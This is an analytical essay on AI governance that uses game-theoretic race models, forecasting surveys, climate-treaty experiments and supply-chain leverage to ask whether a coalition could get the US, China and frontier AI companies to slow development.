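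Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplying those chances together. Trump won, though one result can't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong. But a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the next three should rise.

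The same applies to coalitions. Suppose there is an even chance that an accident frightens governments. If it does, each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 40% chance. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 17%

This is about twice the earlier figure. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance would be 60%. Conditions can also work against each other, which could push the chance below 8%. For example, a larger coalition has more power over outsiders but is harder to monitor.

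A goal can also be more likely than any single route to it. Three independent routes with an 8% chance each would give about a 22% chance that at least one succeeds. However, most routes to an AI agreement need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so they would tend to fail together, and having several routes would raise the overall chance by less than this.

The calculation can also show what to investigate first. In the next example, the five conditions are again independent but have unequal chances, and the chance that all five hold is still about 8%.

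| Condition | Invented chance | Chance of all five after learning that this one holds |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition is large or well placed enough | 90% | 9% |
| Actors want the change | 80% | 10% |
| Members can check compliance | 60% | 13% |
| The arrangement lasts | 50% | 16% |
| Competition permits it | 36% | 22% |

An analyst with time to study only one condition should usually choose the weakest. Learning that it holds nearly triples the chance of success, while learning that the strongest holds hardly changes it. Learning that any condition fails reduces the chance to zero, and the weakest is the most likely to fail. Another condition may be a better choice if the weakest can't be studied yet. Engineers can test inspection methods now, but nobody can find out before signing whether an agreement will last 20 years. The choice may also differ when conditions are linked, because evidence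 about one is then also evidence about the rest. In the example with the frightening accident, learning that any one condition holds raises the chance of all five from 17% to 28%.

### What experts and forecasters expect

A *policy Delphi* is an anonymous survey in several rounds that maps disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards a consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one held in mid-2024 with 29 European specialists in AI policy. One question was whether international treaties or governing bodies would provide robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86% thought this desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Asked about safety concerns leading to severe restrictions on larger AI models within a few years, 48% were in favour and 46% thought it unlikely.

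Ojanen and colleagues conclude that experts see the most desirable policies as some of the least feasible. They think the idea of an AI race contributes to this, because it makes the options people want look like ways of losing. But the panel rated how probable the treaties were, so a respondent could have thought governments would succeed if they tried and still given a treaty a low rating because they expected nobody to attempt it. The panel was also almost entirely from outside industry, and only 22 people answered the first round, so the 28% amounts to about six of them.

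Forecasters give more precise answers to narrower questions. Metaculus publishes such forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029? (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 9% |
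| Will both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development? (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Will both sign such a treaty? (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 |
| Will the US sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031? (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 5% |
| Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030? (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | 50% |

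The two forecasts of a treaty between the United States and China are rough, since only about 20 people contributed to each. The 9% forecast for an agreement to limit frontier AI falls within the 5% to 20% that AI 2040 gives its own plan.

Wording accounts for some of the differences. A country can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it, and a treaty that only monitors AI is easier to agree on than one that limits it. Informal understandings would probably not count. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. The survey on restricted releases had a similar problem. On 12 June 2026, two days after it closed, the American government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models,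 but the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Experts and superforecasters both gave the 50% figure for domestic restrictions, which is far higher than the probability Metaculus users give a deal with China. This somewhat supports Kokotajlo's revised view that the United States should regulate its own companies first, although a government might restrict one release and go no further.

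A coalition would learn more from *conditional* forecasts, such as the chance that China would accept limits if the United States proposed them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts think they still trail the best human forecasters on these. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, an agreement with China might be more likely in futures where Congress passes a strict AI law, but only because a frightening accident would lead to both. Passing the law without the accident might do little to persuade China.

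## Does competition leave room to slow down?

People who doubt that Washington and Beijing will ever limit AI usually argue that whoever slows down will fall behind competitors. The broadest version of this argument, *technological determinism*, applies to all technology and holds that technology follows a path of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for it, *military-economic adaptationism*. Countries and companies that adopt technologies useful for fighting or producing grow at the expense of their competitors, which then copy them, lose wars or go out of business. The technology eventually spreads everywhere, even if hardly anyone wanted the result.

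Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreign trade for over two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports, Japan built railways, a conscript army and a steam-powered navy within a few decades.

Dafoe limits the claim mainly to large scales, where many states compete over long periods and may have little choice about which technologies spread. Within one company or country over a few years, laws, accidents and personal decisions matter much more. Delaying superintelligence by ten years is therefore much easier for a coalition than preventing it forever. But if a lead in AI turned into military dominance within months, rivals could overtake the states that held back well before the ten years were over.

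Competitive selection also depends on some countries surviving. It can weed out a technology that ruins the countries that adopt it, but not one that ruins every country at once. People can foresee such a disaster, though, and much of the dispute is about whether foreseeing it would change what they do.

### Five conditions for failure

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that foresight is not enough. Coordination fails, in Dasdan's account, when five conditions hold:

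1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each can hold back or push ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
3. Pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do (*dominance*).
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pushed ahead.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement.

Removing any one of these conditions can be enough to solve the problem. Ice hockey players, for example, once played without helmets because it gave them a slight edge, although they would all have been safer wearing them. A binding league rule requiring helmets removes the fifth condition.

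Dasdan thinks AI development meets all five. A company may capture the market if it rushes while its rivals hold back, and may disappear if it holds back while they rush. OpenAI is an example of this pressure. It started as a nonprofit but needed capital for compute, so it created a capped-profit company in 2019 and turned that into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to combine, though. Dasdan argues that the winner of a race would probably deploy AI it couldn't control, "rendering the expected utility of 'winning' negative even for the victor". But a company that believed this would have no reason to race against rivals who were holding back. Racing would then no longer be the dominant strategy, and Dasdan's proof shows that restraint can be stable in that case.

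Dasdan acknowledges that the argument depends on how likely and severe a disaster is, and on whether the people in charge take that risk into account. Those who don't believe in the danger are the most trapped by competition, even though they would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff.

### Two games

The formal literature on AI races began with a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In this model, each team decides how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The less careful the first team to finish was, the more likely a disaster for everyone. Teams take less care when there are more of them or when they dislike one another more. A team that completely loathes its rivals regards losing to them as no better than a disaster. Later models let a disaster be far worse than losing, which can change the kind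 of game being played.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a steady pace and accelerating by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both develop at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

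Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and c is only 1 (all invented figures). Each cell gives country 1's expected payoff, then country 2's.

| Small disaster cost (c = 1) | Country 2 stays steady | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays steady | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If country 2 stays steady, country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by staying steady. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by staying steady. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although they would each get 6 if both stayed steady. Now suppose the loss from a disaster rises to 4.

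| Large disaster cost (c = 4) | Country 2 stays steady | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays steady | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Country 1 now does better by staying steady if country 2 does, but it still does better by accelerating if country 2 accelerates. The game has two *equilibria*, combinations of choices from which neither side would gain by changing course alone. Both countries stay steady in one and accelerate in the other.

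The switch happens where c, the loss from disaster, equals the gain from accelerating alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example. But the second equilibrium remains however large c becomes. Once country 2 accelerates, both countries bear the loss whatever country 1 does, so country 1 still gains 2 by accelerating.

Fear does lower the level of trust that restraint requires. In this example, a country should stay steady if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is above 2 ÷ c. That threshold is 50% when c is 4 and 20% when c is 10. When c is 1, even complete trust isn't enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for similar reasons. It argues that a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers and undermine liberal democracy, both of which would add to c.

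Even a prisoner's dilemma leaves some room to slow down if the countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which both countries stay steady until one accelerates, and then both race permanently. With the first table's figures, and ignoring any gains from AI before AGI arrives, a country that accelerates first gets 7 if AGI arrives before the other reacts and 5 if it doesn't. Staying steady gives it 6. Accelerating is therefore the better choice only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the other side reacts. So an agreement that works while AGI is ten years away could fail when AGI is six months away.

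### How much fear is enough?

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, thinks superintelligence is not comparable to nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rivals don't attack because it could retaliate. In his view, building superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that didn't build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

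*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from 2026, replies that what deters each side is the disaster itself. If a rival is holding back, building superintelligence makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below

W ÷ (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad the disaster would be, both compared with nobody building it. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, as Ash says. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of disaster of 10% or more.

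But leaders might value winning more than this suggests. A reader of the post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Leaders may also see more to gain from winning as they become more afraid of disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that governments which took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In the example with two countries, if the gain from accelerating alone rises from 2 to 8 and the harm from disaster rises from 4 to 10, the trust each country needs rises from 50% to 80%, even though both are more afraid than before.

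In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster has to be for two states to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. The following results are for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race that a small advantage usually decides. Under their formulas, both states race if the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. In between, the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. With twice as much uncertainty about who would win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed.

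When one state has a large lead, it will pause readily, but the trailing state may see this caution as a chance to overtake. If a small advantage usually decides the race, the trailing state pauses only if a disaster would be at least about four times as bad as a safe win would be good. This suggests that in an agreement between the United States and China, the trailing country might need more persuading.

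A "pause" in this model still ends with one side winning safely, so the result supports slower, safer development more than it supports a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes the 2023 American executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, competitors rush to deploy AGI even when they expect a net loss from doing so. The size of the shared risk doesn't affect whether a player waits, so a greater risk widens the range of conditions in which players rush at an expected loss. This makes sense if each player assumes that someone will deploy AGI anyway, since its own restraint would then give up the prize without preventing the disaster. The models differ mainly in whether holding back can avert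 a disaster or only change who causes it. A coalition that includes everyone near the frontier can avert one, but a single cautious company might not.

### A race in which companies can change speed

In most of these models, the players choose only once or pick between two speeds. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed at any moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (as fast as possible). A company's capability is its total progress so far, so one unit equals a year of work at full speed.

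The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that people can handle safely at a given time. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a *hazard*, a continuing chance of disaster that may increase as the company gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the company stops above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

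Each unit of a company's capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose that the companies start level with each other and with the safety threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ per year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. As multiples of current annual profit, the two courses are worth

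pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the pair gives up by slowing down, and the condition does not depend on the discount rate. If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.2, profits grow by about 20% a year under racing and about 10% under pacing. The cutoff is then a hazard of 0.10 a year, or a 39% chance of disaster over five years.

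This condition shows only what the companies would prefer if they chose together. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer joint restraint but neither practises it, so Fudenberg and Koh also check what each company would gain by acting alone. In their basic model, each company sees the other's capability immediately and can move just as fast. If one speeds up, the other immediately does too, so the first gains no lead and both end up racing. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium exactly when the companies jointly prefer it.

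If its rival will race no matter what, a company that slowed down would lose its position and gain only a brief period of safety. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3 (again invented), the model has three regions.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 a year | Yes | No |
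| 0.10 to 0.25 a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.25 a year | No | Yes |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt. Both companies would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Even a small loss from slowing down alone can keep the race going. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would reduce the payoff from racing by the same amount.

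Faster safety research makes pacing easier, mainly because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. It also makes a race less dangerous, but that matters less in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.10 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.10.

Starting late makes pacing harder. With a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 25% a year, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold would stop and wait only if safety would catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise, both would prefer to race and accept the danger. If a coalition postpones action until the risk is obvious, its members might no longer want to wait.

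### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed delay before a new capability becomes public, starts to earn money and creates danger. A company can then race in secret during the delay and keep its lead even if its rival responds as soon as it finds out.

Below the lower cutoff, companies can't sustain pacing however short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the delay is, although a race is also always possible in this region. Between the cutoffs, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above, companies facing a hazard of 0.11 can sustain pacing only if they can hide their progress for no more than about five months. At 0.15, the limit is more than two years. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is only just great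 enough to justify restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as the research group METR work inside them. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, knowing more about rivals' progress can make a disaster more likely. This is probably because teams in that model choose once and can't react later. A team that learns it is narrowly behind has a reason to cut corners, but it can't reward a rival's restraint or respond to cheating. Transparency seems more likely to help when companies can adjust their speed as they go.

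### Where the model could mislead

The first doubtful assumption is that there are only two companies. A third company that started a year behind and kept racing would catch a pair moving at half speed in two years, and the pair would then need its cooperation too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed and increases the risk. In the paper's model, firms in a large enough market race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Mergers could help in some circumstances, but they would also leave fewer companies in control of AI. Another problem with agreements among many players is that some can stay outside and still benefit.

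Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know the hazard and where the safety threshold lies. In reality nobody knows either of these, and the company that worries least may determine how fast both companies move. If one company believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.30, the first sees no reason to slow down, and the second can't make the world safe by stopping alone.

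The surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite don't establish whether companies would slow down. Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but this was the total chance, not the chance per year. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is a hazard of about 0.01 per year, a tenth of the lower cutoff in the example. At that hazard, even quite worried companies would race. However, the companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Executives who also cared about their own lives, or anyone else's, would slow down at a much lower hazard.

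Another assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If slowing down reduced g from 0.5 to 0.3 because alignment researchers had fewer new models to study, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.10 to 0.14, and pacing would be harder to sustain. If the companies instead raised g to 0.8 by moving staff and compute into safety research, the cutoff would fall to 0.04. An agreement that only slows companies down is therefore likely to be less stable than one that also commits them to safety work.

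Finally, Fudenberg and Koh assume that neither company can ever move faster than the other and that no capability wins the race outright. These assumptions fit companies selling similar products better than states that expect superintelligence to bring military dominance, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If a lead keeps growing, as adherents of the dominance doctrine believe, even a short secret sprint might put the leader too far ahead to catch. Companies would then have to start pacing earlier, while they could still catch up with a rival that stopped pacing.

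## When can a coalition change what outsiders do?

Two companies that slow down together can lose their lead to a third that doesn't, so a coalition that leaves anyone out needs some influence over outsiders. It might win them over by having many members, offer an agreement that nobody gains by leaving, or put those who stay outside at a disadvantage.

### The committed minority

A *critical mass* is the share of a group that has to adopt a new behaviour before the rest follow. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) looked for it in a simulated population whose members hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion they hold to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that opinion. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed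 group that always holds A.

A spreads quickly if the committed group exceeds about 10% of the population. If the group is smaller, the time until everyone adopts A grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large population it may never happen in practice. Other models give different thresholds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others.

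In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met a random partner and both typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

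In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other players switched. One of these groups had just one more confederate than a group where most did not switch.

The players' behavior fitted a model in which people choose a name based on what roughly their last 12 partners used. Suppose a player switches when most of those 12 used the new name. The chance that most of them were confederates is about 1.4% if confederates make up 25% of the group, but less than 0.1% if they make up 15%. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

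But nobody in this game cared which name won, and once enough people used the new name, the others could switch at no cost and earn more. Xie and colleagues say that their model suits opinions people can change with little sacrifice, and Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. An AI company that slows down, however, may lose customers and perhaps its lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by not being cautious, however many others are. In a stag hunt, enough cautious companies could make restraint the better choice for the rest, but the share required would depend on what each company stood to lose.

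AI governance also has more than one committed minority, and the people determined to win the AI race are at least as committed as those who want to slow it. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) reviews models with two opposed committed minorities and reports that the larger one wins, while minorities of equal size prevent consensus. The idea of a critical mass probably applies better to matters that resemble a naming convention, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents.

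### Why deep agreements stay small

No world government exists to enforce treaties, so a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, showed that such treaties tend to attract many members when cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway, and few when it would add a lot.

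Suppose ten identical countries can cut pollution. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*² ÷ 2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because cutting more would add more to its costs than to its benefits. If all ten act alone, each ends up with a net benefit of 9.5. Members of a coalition also count the benefit to one another, so each member of a coalition of four cuts four units.

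| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

All ten countries would be far better off if they cut emissions together, but each would be better off still if the other nine did so without it. When a member leaves, the remaining members cut less, which punishes the leaver a little, but in groups of more than three the punishment is too small to prevent leaving. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gets the same result from a similar model and calls it the small coalition paradox, since stable coalitions have two or three members however many countries there are.

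The ten countries could instead sign a shallow treaty to cut 1.2 units each. Each would get 11.28, and a country that left while the others kept cutting would gain only 0.02, so even the mildest punishment would deter it. Under a treaty to cut the ideal ten units each, a country would gain 40.5 by leaving. To cancel that gain, the other nine would have to abandon nearly half of their own cuts, which would hurt them too. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett gives this as the reason cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most. Large gains tempt countries to free-ride, and the penalties needed to stop them would hurt the countries imposing them too much to be credible.

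Barrett also argues that if a treaty can stop countries from staying out, it can also stop members from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member. This depends on the other members noticing the cheating.

Every cut in pollution reduces the harm, but the danger from superintelligence depends mostly on the least careful developer near the frontier. This gives a frontier company that believes in the danger less reason to leave a pact, because leaving would destroy the safety it had hoped to enjoy for free. But it also means that nine cautious developers out of ten might achieve almost nothing. A shallow treaty signed by 150 countries with no frontier companies would look far more impressive but achieve even less.

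### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe can keep a group cooperating without any penalty, provided that people know roughly what would set it off. In an experiment published in 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation within groups, but cooperation collapsed when people were unsure what threshold would trigger it.

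Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 and ten costing €1, and every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students announced non-binding pledges. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but in four versions the students knew only the range it would be drawn from.

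| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The sharp drop between the second and third rows follows from arithmetic. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lies within a range of ten chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips, one more chip is worth only €0.75. Self-interested players should therefore stop cooperating once the range is wider than about 16 chips, and the students largely did.

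Scientists might be able to narrow the range in time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed this range. Groups with no warning averaged a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A warning that the threshold lay within 30% of $120 did not help (38%). Groups warned that it lay within 10% had a 61% chance, but with only ten groups of each kind, the difference could have been luck.

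For AI, the uncertainty is much greater. The limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty is a hundredth of the level at which Belfield would start regulating them. The two figures serve different purposes, but the gap suggests how little anyone knows about where the threshold lies. The students stopped cooperating when the threshold was uncertain by only about 7% either way. Negotiators can write an exact limit into a treaty, but slightly exceeding it would not set off the catastrophe, so fear alone would not make anyone respect it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries facing an uncertain threshold need penalties, such as the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer.

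### Making it expensive to stay out

Nordhaus designed his *climate club* around such a penalty. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, say $25 a ton, and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, not to match the pollution in each product.

In one example, the other rich countries have already joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The table gives the United States' annual gain or loss in billions of dollars.

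| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined the climate club. At carbon prices of up to $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50 it took about 5%, and at $100 some regions stayed out even at 10%. Bourany (2024) similarly finds that a club can take in more countries only by lowering its carbon tax.

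Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but in Nordhaus's model his tariffs make members richer, so the threat to impose them is believable. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) concedes that its version may depend on the United States either joining or taking no countermeasures. That is a lot to assume, since in October 2025 governments postponed a planned charge on shipping emissions for a year after Washington threatened supporters of the charge with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees.

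The club's effect also depends on who starts it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, calculate that a club could achieve 33% to 68% of the ideal cut in carbon emissions, depending on whether the European Union founds it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. Every country ends up joining in all three cases. Ordinary border taxes on carbon, which do not reward countries for joining, achieve only 3.4% of the ideal cut.

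A *minimum-participation clause* works without a penalty. It lets a treaty take effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so no country has to make sacrifices while the others hold back. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) notes that almost all environmental treaties have one. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows that self-interested countries can choose such a clause and that it can sustain a larger coalition.

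In the example with ten countries, a clause that required all ten to join would make joining the better choice. A country that refused would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, while joining would get it 50. But the others might not stick to the clause. If one country refused, the remaining nine could get 41.5 each by going ahead without it, and only 9.5 by giving up. A country that expects them to go ahead would do better to refuse and get 81.5.

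A minimum-participation clause also gives power to any country needed to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries that produced at least 55% of the developed world's emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

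Anthropic has said that it expects to slow down if the other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same, which is an informal clause of this kind. The condition protects Anthropic from slowing down alone, but any one of those developers can prevent it from taking effect.

### Counting compute instead of countries

An AI treaty could follow Kyoto and count a share of something other than countries, most obviously compute, which is very unevenly spread. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, from September 2026, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. He gives no source, but Epoch AI found the same American and Chinese shares in a dataset of AI supercomputers. That dataset dates from 2025 and covered only an estimated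 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the figures are rough and may be out of date.

Even so, they show that the number of members matters little. A coalition of every country except the United States and China would contain about 99% of the world's states but only about 10% of its compute. A treaty that took effect once its members held half of the world's compute could not start without the United States, and one that required 90% could not start without China either. The 90% threshold would protect both countries from having to act alone, but it would also give each a veto.

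Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. Bringing in more states would make that work more representative of the world, but it would do very little to slow AI training runs in Texas, for example.

Who owns compute matters as well as where it is. American companies own data centres abroad, so the US government can influence some of the computing capacity counted in other countries' shares. Host governments can still inspect those data centres or cut off their electricity.

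### What middle powers could withhold

States other than the United States and China have little compute of their own, but some of them supply things that both need.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns; Japan supplies other tools and chemicals | Existing chips keep working, and ASML's machines contain American technology |
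| Chip production | Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips | Taiwan relies on American support against China |
| Fast memory | South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it | America's Micron also makes it, and South Korea hosts American troops |
| Markets | The European Union, Japan, India and others | Their own businesses want the best models, and Washington can cut off access |
| Talent | Many countries train researchers who work in American laboratories | Governments can offer them jobs but can't order them home |

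Equipment and memory give the strongest leverage because AI companies can't quickly replace them. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave the world with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. But if South Korea stopped exporting memory, it would lose a large part of its exports, and its customers would pay Micron or others to expand. The embargo would hurt the country imposing it, as sanctions ordinarily do, unlike the sanctions in Nordhaus's model, which benefit the countries that impose them.

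If middle powers withheld advanced chipmaking machines and fast memory from everyone, they would also slow American companies much more than Chinese ones, giving China a better chance of catching up. China already does without ASML's most advanced machines, because the Dutch government, after American lobbying, has withheld the export licence since 2019. Nvidia also has far more fast memory than Huawei. To put equal pressure on both countries, the coalition would need other leverage over China, most likely access to the markets where it sells its manufactured goods.

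Proposals for a middle-power coalition range from pooling resources to economic warfare. Miailhe, writing after that month's calls for joint pacing, wants middle powers to combine their computing budgets and public research institutions in what some call a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. He thinks this would give them leverage and a better claim to take part in verification. In January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together on many issues, including AI, so they would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

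*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Behrens and two co-authors, late 2025) goes much further. Its coalition would start without either superpower. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and impose harsher penalties as an outsider's research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to self-defence.

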